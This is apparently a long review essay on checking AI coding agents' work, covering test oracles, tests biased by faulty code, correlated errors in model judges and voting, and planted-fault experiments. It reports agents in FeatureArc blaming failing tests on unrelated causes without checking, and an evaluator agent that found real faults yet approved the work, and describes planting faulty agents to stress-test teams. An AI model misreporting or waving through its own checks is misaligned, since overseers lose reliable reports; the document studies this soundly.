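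Even a good oracle can catch errors only on the inputs that someone tries. Checking against the shop's request reveals the planner's mistake only if the tester picks a customer who is within 30 days of delivery but more than 30 days past the order. Tests based on the code are still useful as regression tests, which show when a later change alters existing behaviour but assume that the existing behaviour is right.

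Models can write useful test oracles from a request alone. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) took ten real bugs from a Java library, wrote a business requirement for each by hand, and asked five models for oracles without showing them the code. The oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program, though results varied a lot between bugs and models. Ma wrote each requirement by comparing the faulty code with the repaired code, so it covered the behaviour that had gone wrong, which real requests rarely do.

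Many defects fall outside the request. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 212 pairs of changes to open-source software in which the second change fixed a defect that the first had introduced, typically about three months earlier. In one case, a contributor to the testing tool pytest made it recognise Python environments by a standard marker file. The change passed review, but environments made with the popular tool conda don't have that file, and users reported the breakage 23 days later.

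Eleven models had to make the first change in each pair. On average, they completed the stated task in 60.7% of cases, but completed it and also avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5%. When Patel and colleagues told the models about the defect, the average success rate was 91.2%, so the hard part was anticipating it. Asking the models to look ahead helped some of them (Claude Opus 5 gained 11 points), but often made them worse at the original task. The results show that a tester could check everything in the request and still miss a serious fault. Human developers had missed every one of these defects too, so the low scores aren't evidence that agents are worse at this than people.

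### Tests written with sight of faulty code

AgentCoder hid the code from its test designer on the suspicion that a tester who sees the code will copy its flaws. The paper compared this separate designer with a single agent that wrote the code and then the tests in one conversation. A test counted as correct if the benchmark's own solution passed it. On HumanEval, 87.8% of the separate designer's tests were correct, compared with 61.0% of the single agent's, and on MBPP the figures were 89.9% and 51.8%. The team with a separate designer also solved more HumanEval tasks, 79.9% against 71.3%.

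The test designer could not see the code, had only one job, and had its own instructions, which asked for ordinary, extreme and very large inputs. The comparison therefore supports the whole arrangement but does not show how much of the benefit came from hiding the code.

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the code's effect more directly by giving eleven models the same task descriptions with either a correct or a faulty program. On HumanEval, 80.4% of the tests were correct when the models saw correct code and 57.1% when they saw faulty code. The share of bugs the tests found fell from 87.4% to 75.0%. In 41 examples from real projects, where the models saw only code, the share of bugs found fell from 13.5% to 7.1%.

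A pipeline can show the tester the coder's program or withhold it, but it can't guarantee that the program is correct. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compared these two options. Five models wrote programs, and the study kept faulty ones that ran without crashing and passed at least half of the reference tests. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without it. Telling the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

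Hiding the code therefore nearly doubled the catch rate, but three quarters of the faults still went undetected. The faults were deliberately difficult and most of the models were small, so catch rates would probably be higher with a frontier model and ordinary mistakes.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) gives an example of a model mistaking a bug for the intended behavior. The model had to judge whether a test's expected value, the largest possible integer, was right. The faulty code returned −2, and the model rejected the correct value, explaining that the method "is expected to return -2".

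### Tests that protect a fault

A test written to match faulty code does more harm than a missing test, because it fails when someone repairs the fault. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often a model writes such tests. They took 145 past changes to three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small errors that the projects' own tests did not catch. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the faulty code and had it write a test for each planted error, with up to six attempts to make the test pass. They then ran every test on both the faulty and the correct version.

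Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the bug by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions. In one SciPy example, the planted bug reversed a check for a missing setting, so the program's default use raised an error, and the generated test passed only if that error occurred.

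Many tools make this worse by keeping a generated test only if it passes on the current code, and repairing or discarding it otherwise. A test that reveals an existing fault fails on that code, so these tools never keep it as written. Charoosaei and colleagues could count such tests only because they kept the ones that still failed after the last attempt. They recommend that tools report a failing test as a possible fault in the code.

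They also followed the 2,480 fault-protecting tests that had later changes to track. By the end of the period studied, 83% to 91% still protected against their fault, and most of the rest dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code. The planted errors were artificial and the model was small, but a stronger model would be subject to the same rule. It would also lack the same information, because the procedure never told the model separately what the change was for.

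Coverage, the share of code that the tests run, doesn't reveal the problem. *The Rise of Agentic Testing* (Naqvi, Baqar and Mohammad, 2026) describes a team of testing agents that stops when its tests run at least 95% of the code and no more than 2% of them fail. Average coverage rose from 72.8% to 94.9%, but the evaluation doesn't count how many faults the tests caught. The faulty refund program could easily meet both conditions. In the study by Charoosaei and colleagues, 41% to 70% of the tests passed on both versions, so they added coverage without detecting anything.

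A test cannot catch an error in a line it never runs, so low coverage means that errors can go undetected. According to *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), existing tests ran only 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. A message that all existing tests passed is not evidence that the remaining lines are correct.

### Whether agents gain from writing their own tests

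Agents that write code often write tests as they go. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed how six models worked on the same 500 software issues. GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

That comparison mixes testing habits with general ability, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write new test files, and asked Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to. GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues under both sets of instructions, gaining 27 and losing 27. Gemini solved 5 fewer when asked to write tests, and Kimi and DeepSeek solved 13 and 9 fewer when asked not to. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the results don't rule out a loss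 of several percentage points from not writing tests. Agents that did not write test files could still run the project's existing tests.

Many of these files also did little actual testing. For issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value and 5 that checked one. Printing can help an agent understand a program, but the agent must then judge each value without an expected result set in advance.

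An agent that writes both the tests and the code can make the same mistake in each, even when it writes the tests first and has no code to copy. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an account of a small trial by someone at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a tests-first run in which the program added a headcount to a total in dollars and a test required the wrong total. Other tests ran the program's own code to produce the "expected" answer. The trial found no clear benefit from writing tests first when one agent did both, but it had only a few runs and relied on another model to judge quality, so it is weak evidence about the average effect.

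*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) contrasts this way of working with standards for critical software, which require technical, managerial and financial independence between the people who build and the people who verify. A separate tester may not be enough if the coder can run the checks without limit. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that a passing score then doesn't show that the agent built what the user requested, because it may have built only what the checks cover. Evaluations often keep some tests hidden for this reason.

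### FeatureArc: ten agents checking their own work

The most detailed evidence on agents' own testing comes from *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of 73 features taken from the histories of 53 open-source projects. Each feature is divided into 2 to 10 stages, for 263 stages in total. Ten agents each built all the features. An agent received one stage's specification at a time and kept the same conversation and files throughout. It could test its code in any way, but it was never shown the results of the benchmark's hidden tests, and the code from a failed stage stayed in place.

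The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of whole features worked at the end. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%. For features with five or more stages, the success rate was 1.5%.

Agents passed the hidden tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous stage, and 22.6% of the time when they had failed it. Difficult features could cause several failures in a row, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents at the same stage of the same feature. The gap was almost as large, at 72.6% against 29.0%. It also appeared within every agent's own results, so it does not arise only because stronger agents are more likely to have passed the previous stage.

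Like SWE-Milestone, FeatureArc shows how building on faulty work harms later work, and it also examines whether agents noticed the fault. Three models labelled the logs, and one researcher checked a sample without seeing their labels. Earlier defects caused or contributed to 72.9% of the failures at later stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. The main problem was therefore that agents didn't notice errors, although the errors they did notice may also have been easier to repair.

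The agents tested their work, and in 73.8% of stages their last test run passed. The table compares those stages with all stages.

| Stages | Passed the hidden tests, all stages | Passed the hidden tests, where the agent's own last tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a passed stage | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% |

A passing self-test raised the chance that the work was right by only one or two percentage points, whether or not the agent had already failed. Wang and colleagues emphasise how unreliable passing self-tests become after a failure, when three quarters of them accompany faulty work. Judging from the table, this is probably because much more of the work is faulty at that point.

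The published figures imply a catch rate of roughly 15%. The agent's own last tests had failed in about 200 of the 1,304 stages that failed the hidden tests. They had also failed in about 165 of the 1,326 stages that passed, a false alarm rate of 13%. Because the last tests flagged good work almost as often as faulty work, they are nearly useless as a gate. These rates cover only the last test run, however, and earlier runs may have exposed many errors that the agent then fixed.

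When the last tests failed, the agents said the failure was unrelated to their change or older than it in 321 of 367 cases. They had checked by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321. Some of the explanations were probably right, since 45% of these stages passed the hidden tests.

A tester agent can write down the wrong expected result even when the specifications provide the correct one. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages where the agent had tested every requirement, its tests had passed, and no earlier stage had just failed, but the hidden tests still failed. In 34 of them, a specification stated the correct result outright, and in another 12 it followed from the specifications.

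In FeatureArc, the same agent planned, coded and tested, so the study gives a baseline for separate testers but does not measure them. A fresh agent given the specifications of every stage so far might find errors the coder overlooked, or it might misread the same sentences. Researchers could find out by adding such a tester on the same 73 features and comparing the results with the 28.5% baseline, while giving the single agent the same extra budget.

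### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system with a separate tester. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It leaves out detailed technical decisions because the engineer worried that a mistake in them would spread into everything built on them. A generator then writes the program, and an evaluator clicks through the running program in a browser, as a user would, and checks its database.

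Before the generator wrote each part, it proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. For one part of a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria to verify. If the work fell below a set threshold on any of several measures, the generator got it back with a list of faults.

If the agents agree on criteria in advance, they set the oracle before there is any code to copy. But the criteria still come from the planner's specification, so both agents would probably accept the faulty refund program.

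The engineer compared the three-agent system with a single agent on the game maker, using Claude Opus 4.5. In the single agent's program, the game didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. It also had a planner and a much longer specification, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

The evaluator needed a lot of adjustment. In early runs it found real faults by running the program, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work anyway. It also tried mostly obvious actions and missed subtler bugs. Over several rounds, the engineer compared the verdicts in its logs with their own judgement and changed its instructions to reduce the differences. The evaluator became reasonably strict, though it still missed some bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

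When the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer stopped dividing the work into parts and ran the evaluator only after the generator had finished. The evaluator still helped with the hardest parts, but it became unnecessary for work that the new model could already do reliably. The fix-and-break rule would predict this, since a better generator leaves fewer errors to fix.

The system built a music program for about $124, and the evaluator still found faults in it. It reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on without recording anything. A reviewer reading the code might have found these faults too, but using the program made them obvious. The evaluator was less helpful in judging how the music sounded, because Claude cannot hear.

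This is one engineer's account of a few builds, without counts of the faults that the evaluator caught, missed or wrongly reported. It is good evidence that a tester can find a real fault and still approve the work, because one clear case is enough to show that. The claim that a tester's value depends on how hard the task is for the model is plausible, but it rests on the engineer's impressions and needs a controlled comparison.

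## Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If both miss an error for the same reason, the second approval raises confidence in the work without making it safer.

### The share of errors that two checkers both miss

Suppose each of two checkers misses a share *q* of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss *q*². If their misses have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is

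*q*² + *rq*(1 − *q*)

This follows from the definition of correlation. Suppose each checker scores 1 for an error it misses and 0 for an error it catches. The covariance of the two scores is the share of errors that both miss, minus *q*². Each score has variance *q*(1 − *q*), and *r* is the covariance divided by that variance.

The table uses *q* = 0.3, so a single checker catches 70% of errors. The three middle correlations are averages from the studies of model judges described below.

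| Correlation | Both miss | At least one catches | Gain from the second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 91.0% | 21.0 points |
| 0.21 | 13.4% | 86.6% | 16.6 points |
| 0.39 | 17.2% | 82.8% | 12.8 points |
| 0.56 | 20.8% | 79.2% | 9.2 points |
| 1 | 30.0% | 70.0% | none |

Correlation between reviewers' mistakes slightly reduces how much correct work they block. At a correlation of 0.21, two reviewers that each reject 36% of correct programs would together block 54% of them, rather than 59% if their false alarms were unrelated.

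### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Calculations of its reliability assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

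Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar points, check 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

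Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while the paper's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two of the 1,255, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, programmers had to use the angle at one of three points to determine whether the points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. Having the same teacher doesn't explain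 the faults either, because programs from different universities often failed on the same inputs, in one case on 325 of them.

Voting still helped a lot. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and a vote among three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about 1 per million.

### The dispute, and a repeat with coding agents

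Algirdas Avizienis, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected strongly, arguing that the student programmers had followed no common development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) described a stricter process with explicit diversity requirements and rules to keep the teams apart. In their own study of six programs in six languages, the critics had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

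In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the six-language study had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can also cause failures on the same input, as had happened in their own experiment. Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs, which also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. That study used a method close to the critics' own, and one of the critics was on its team. A stricter process might still reduce shared failures, but nobody had shown this in a controlled comparison.

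Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

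The main cause was one mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs measured the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different tool or language didn't prevent the mistake. There were 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

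A vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. But most of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. The 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex never failed, so any one of them would have done better than the average vote, though a developer couldn't have known that in advance.

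A larger study suggests that the result isn't limited to one missile program. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. A vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all five solutions came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of that expected gain. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, where an independent check would be most useful.

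### Models that give the same wrong answer

These experiments concern agents that write code. Other studies compare models that answer questions or judge other models' answers, which is closer to what a reviewer does.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

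| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more on their wrong answers, by about 7 points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. On HuggingFace, sharing a base architecture added another 8 points. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after accounting for company. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will behave differently. On Helm, one model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

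The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it can't serve as the correlation coefficient in the joint-miss formula. The measure is useless for a reviewer that can only approve or reject, because two wrong verdicts on the same program always match. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, and a few answers marked wrong may reflect mistakes in the answer key.

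The measure does matter when one model checks another's answers. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key, the scores overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the first model had made the same mistake.

### How many votes a panel is worth

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) directly measured the correlation between judges' errors. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. Each judge chose the better answer in 1,133 pairs, and the researchers compared these choices with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206.

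Survey statisticians have a formula for what such a panel is worth. If *n* judges have an average correlation *r*, their combined vote carries the information of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. For this panel, that is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The formula describes how much random variation remains after averaging the votes. It doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, and it doesn't mean that a developer could keep three or four of the ten judges and lose nothing.

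Two other studies used the same formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for an online shop.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
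| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier models came from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors overlapped heavily. Two of these judges, each wrong 8% of the time, would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

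It can therefore be better to pair a strong judge with a weaker one than with another strong one. The correlation between frontier and open models was only 0.07. Extended to unequal error rates, the joint-miss formula implies that a frontier judge and an open judge that is wrong 34% of the time would both be wrong on about 3.6% of items. But they would disagree on about 35% of items, compared with 6% for two frontier judges, and someone would have to settle each disagreement.

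Unanimous approval is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same quality. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel. Some items were ambiguous even to people, but on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. A correlated panel can still be useful, though, and the one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members.

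None of these tasks is code review, so a correlation of 0.21 or 0.56 may not apply to two agents looking for a refund bug. These correlations also include both missed errors and false alarms, while the joint-miss formula uses the correlation between missed errors alone.

### Two kinds of judge with similar errors

Developers might hope that a judge that works differently will be more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any reasoning. All the judges scored the same 5,003 items, such as whether a student's chemistry answer met a criterion.

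Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Sending uncertain cases from a decision model to a language model saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the thresholds.

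The Decider is a retrained language model, so it isn't a test of a wholly different kind of program. Some of the shared errors may also come from the instructions, because the judges read the researchers' versions of the scoring rules, while the human raters had used each benchmark's original instructions. On most of the graded scales, most judges gave lower scores than the human raters had, which could happen if the raters followed unwritten conventions.

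### The case for voting

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) argue that voting can achieve very high reliability. They work at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software. Their target comes from a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million. Their system splits a job into small steps and has five agents do each step separately. A program groups similar answers, and the largest group wins. If the vote is too close, the system adds agents, up to 13.

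If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five agents is wrong in 0.12% of cases, and a majority vote of 13 is wrong in about one in a million. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million steps, compared with 50,000 for a single agent.

The independence assumption fails by their own measurements. They found a correlation of 0.42 between agents using one model, 0.18 after varying the randomness of its output, and about 0.08 between different model families. Their formula for correlated errors is

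(1 − *r*)*P* + *rp*

where *p* is one agent's error rate and *P* is the error rate of an independent vote. With *p* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.08, the result is about 0.5% for five agents and 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, for 13. Adding more agents can't bring it any lower, because *rp* alone is 0.4%. This formula assumes that the agents sometimes all fail together. If some steps are simply harder than others, a standard model of that pattern (the beta-binomial) gives about 1,900 per million for 13 agents with the same correlation.

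Solved correctly, Patel and colleagues' equation shows that a system of 13 agents can tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005. They write that the system can tolerate about 0.99, but the equation gives one minus the tolerable correlation.

The voting rule causes another problem because it accepts a four-to-one vote without calling more agents. Even if the agents' errors were independent, at least four of five would be wrong about 30 times per million. The system could therefore miss its target when the wrong answers match, as they always do on a yes-or-no question.

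The reported measurements don't settle the matter. The paper gives exactly the target rate, 3.4 per million, for financial documents, customer support and contracts, which would be a remarkable coincidence in three separate measurements. Measuring such a low rate is possible, but it would take around a million steps with known answers. For life-critical software, where the permitted failure rates are far lower, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at all.

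Cutting errors from 50,000 per million to 4,000 would still be a large improvement, so voting may well be worthwhile for small steps with short answers. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share. For example, thirteen coders working from the planner's refund specification could all vote for "30 days from order".

### What makes a checker different

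Sagan's warning about backups that fail through a shared cause applies to agents in at least four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Source of the shared error | Example | Does a new role prompt remove it? | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | Coder and reviewer misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way | Probably not | A different model |
| Similar training data | Models from several companies use the wrong circle | Probably not | A program that isn't a language model, or a person with the relevant knowledge |
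| The same faulty specification | Every agent reads "30 days from order" | No | The shop's original request |
| Sight of the first agent's reasoning | The reviewer accepts the coder's explanation of why the code is right | No, if the explanation is still there | Withholding the explanation until the reviewer has reached a verdict |

Studies consistently suggest that changing the prompt does little to make checkers' mistakes more independent, but this is only indirect evidence about role prompts. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers and changed the randomness setting, and the panel's effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found no difference in correlation between judges that shared a prompt style and judges that didn't. Nogueira and colleagues got almost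 no extra benefit from asking for unconventional solutions. None of these changes assigned a role such as "security reviewer", and Kohli notes that such prompts could have a different effect.

A role prompt can still help by making each checker better, as ChatDev's bug-hunting label did. If a prompt cut each checker's miss rate from 30% to 20%, the share of errors that both miss would fall from 13.4% to 7.4%, even if the correlation between their misses stayed at 0.21.

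Changing the model helps more, but not always by much. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's panel, the difference was only about 0.05, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. The new model must also be good at reviewing, since Codex's reviews made Claude's drafts worse.

Changing the model doesn't fix a faulty specification. Similarly, a stronger model didn't prevent the damage from errors in shared input in the REPA experiments.

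The effect of seeing the first agent's reasoning is the least certain of the four. Pang and colleagues warn from their experience at MewDesign that a reviewer with the builder's premise and context may restate the builder's conclusion. They recommend checking against a source that did not produce the original claim, but they did not measure the effect. In the closest experiment, by Konstantinou and colleagues, models detected more faults when they wrote tests without seeing the faulty code. That experiment hid code rather than an explanation, and a persuasive explanation could have a larger or smaller effect.

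A program that isn't a language model can avoid mistakes that come from the way language models learn. A compiler rejects code with a missing function even if the code looks plausible, and a date calculator reliably finds that 5 April is 35 days after 1 March. But someone still has to specify which date the calculator counts from. If a developer takes that rule from the planner's specification, the calculator will reject the customer's refund too.

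## Telling a working check from the appearance of one

A checker with a different model or its own date calculator may still approve nearly everything. To find out whether the checker works, a developer needs to know how much its approval changes the chance that the work is right.

### What an approval is worth

Let *w* be the share of work that is wrong before the check, *c* the catch rate and *h* the false alarm rate. Among the work that the check approves, the share that is still wrong is

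*w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *h*)]

Suppose 20 of every 100 jobs are wrong. A check that catches 50% of the wrong jobs and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones approves 10 wrong jobs and 72 right ones, so 12.2% of the approved jobs are wrong. A check that catches only 10% of the wrong jobs and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones approves 18 wrong jobs and 76 right ones, so 19.1% of the approved jobs are wrong. Approval from the second check adds almost no evidence that a job is right, since 20% of the jobs were wrong before the check.

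When the two rates are equal, approval carries no information at all. The agents' own last tests in FeatureArc came close to this.

Counting a check's rejections or comments doesn't show whether it works. The better of these two checks rejects 18 jobs in 100, and so would a program that rejected 18% of jobs at random. A high pass rate could mean that the work is good or that the check is lax.

Agents also do a lot of checking that achieves little. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents started some kind of verification 99.5% of the time, but many wrong solutions remained, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

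### Planting known errors

Planting errors lets an experimenter measure the catch rate directly, because the experimenter knows what the checker should find. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran an early study of this kind on agent teams, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent in each team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make errors that are hard to spot, or by intercepting its messages and corrupting about a fifth of the lines. The other agents didn't know that one of them was faulty.

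They tested this on six systems and four kinds of task, including programming and translation. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams where all agents talk to one another, and 23.7% in linear chains such as MetaGPT. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain. Only two systems used each structure. In the hierarchical teams, several agents also worked on the same subtask, whereas a chain had a single coder. The ranking may therefore depend as much on having a second answer as on the quality of the oversight.

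Huang and colleagues then added an Inspector, an agent that reads and corrects every message, and a Challenger, an instruction telling each agent to question what it receives. Together, the two restored 96.4% of the performance lost in one system under one kind of fault, although the abstract reports this as recovering up to 96.4% of errors. The table shows the share of programming tasks that this system solved.

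| | No additions | Inspector | Inspector and Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 76.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Corrupted messages | 40.9% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

When the experimenters planted errors, the Inspector alone recovered 95% of the loss from rewritten instructions and 76% of the loss from corrupted messages. But it barely helped with the team's own errors. Without planted errors, nearly a quarter of the programs were still wrong, and the Inspector raised the success rate by only 0.2 points, less than one task out of 164.

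This is probably because the Inspector ran on the same model as the coder. Most planted errors were in programs the model could write correctly, so a second copy could fix them. The team's own errors were more likely to occur on problems the model couldn't solve.

Planting errors can also change how agents check. In one case, an obvious planted error made another agent send the code back, and the revision also fixed a fault that was already there. Some teams scored higher with planted errors than without them.

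### Separating noticing, fixing and finishing

A catch rate doesn't show what happens after an agent notices an error. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, measured separately how often a system reacts to a planted fault, how often the reaction fixes it, and how often the task then succeeds. They planted 15 types of fault in three systems and tested each system with GPT-5 and, separately, with DeepSeek-V3. Their main score is the share of tasks a system still solves with the fault, out of those it solves without it.

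MetaGPT's score fell as low as 43.8% when its plans were unworkable. Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and has a judge agent that can send answers back, stayed above 89%. Jia and colleagues credit the feedback loop. They may be right, but MetaGPT was writing programs, so the gap may reflect the kind of task as well as the design of the team.

When the user's instructions contained faults, MetaGPT kept at most 13.7% of its successes and Table-Critic kept 17% to 41%. These faults most resemble the refund mistake, but some made it impossible for any checker to work out the original instruction. For example, an instruction to sort by revenue became one to organise the data "appropriately". A low score therefore doesn't show that the checking was poor.

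The measure of how often a team reacts can mislead too. When the planted fault was an instruction to trust other agents blindly, the measured rate was 100%, but MetaGPT completed none of the tasks. The main score also excludes tasks that a system fails without any planted fault, so it would have missed the Inspector's weakness entirely.

Newer tools make such tests easier to run. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records matching logs of a workflow with and without a planted fault, though users still have to compare the logs themselves. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) focuses on communication faults and gives the usual reason for planting them, which is that many are too rare or too dependent on timing to wait for.

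### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Individual planted errors can look realistic. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators mistook 164 of 196 model-written faulty programs for students' work. As a group, though, the model's errors were too uniform. About two thirds were wrong conditions or wrong boundaries, while 28% of the students' errors fitted none of the named categories. Testing on the artificial set would therefore overstate the ability of a reviewer that is good at catching textbook mistakes.

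Planted errors may not test a checker well even when they match the types of errors models make naturally. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted errors covered nearly all the mistakes the models made on their own, but training on them did not teach the models to correct their own work. The study was about training, so it is only indirect evidence about tests of checkers.

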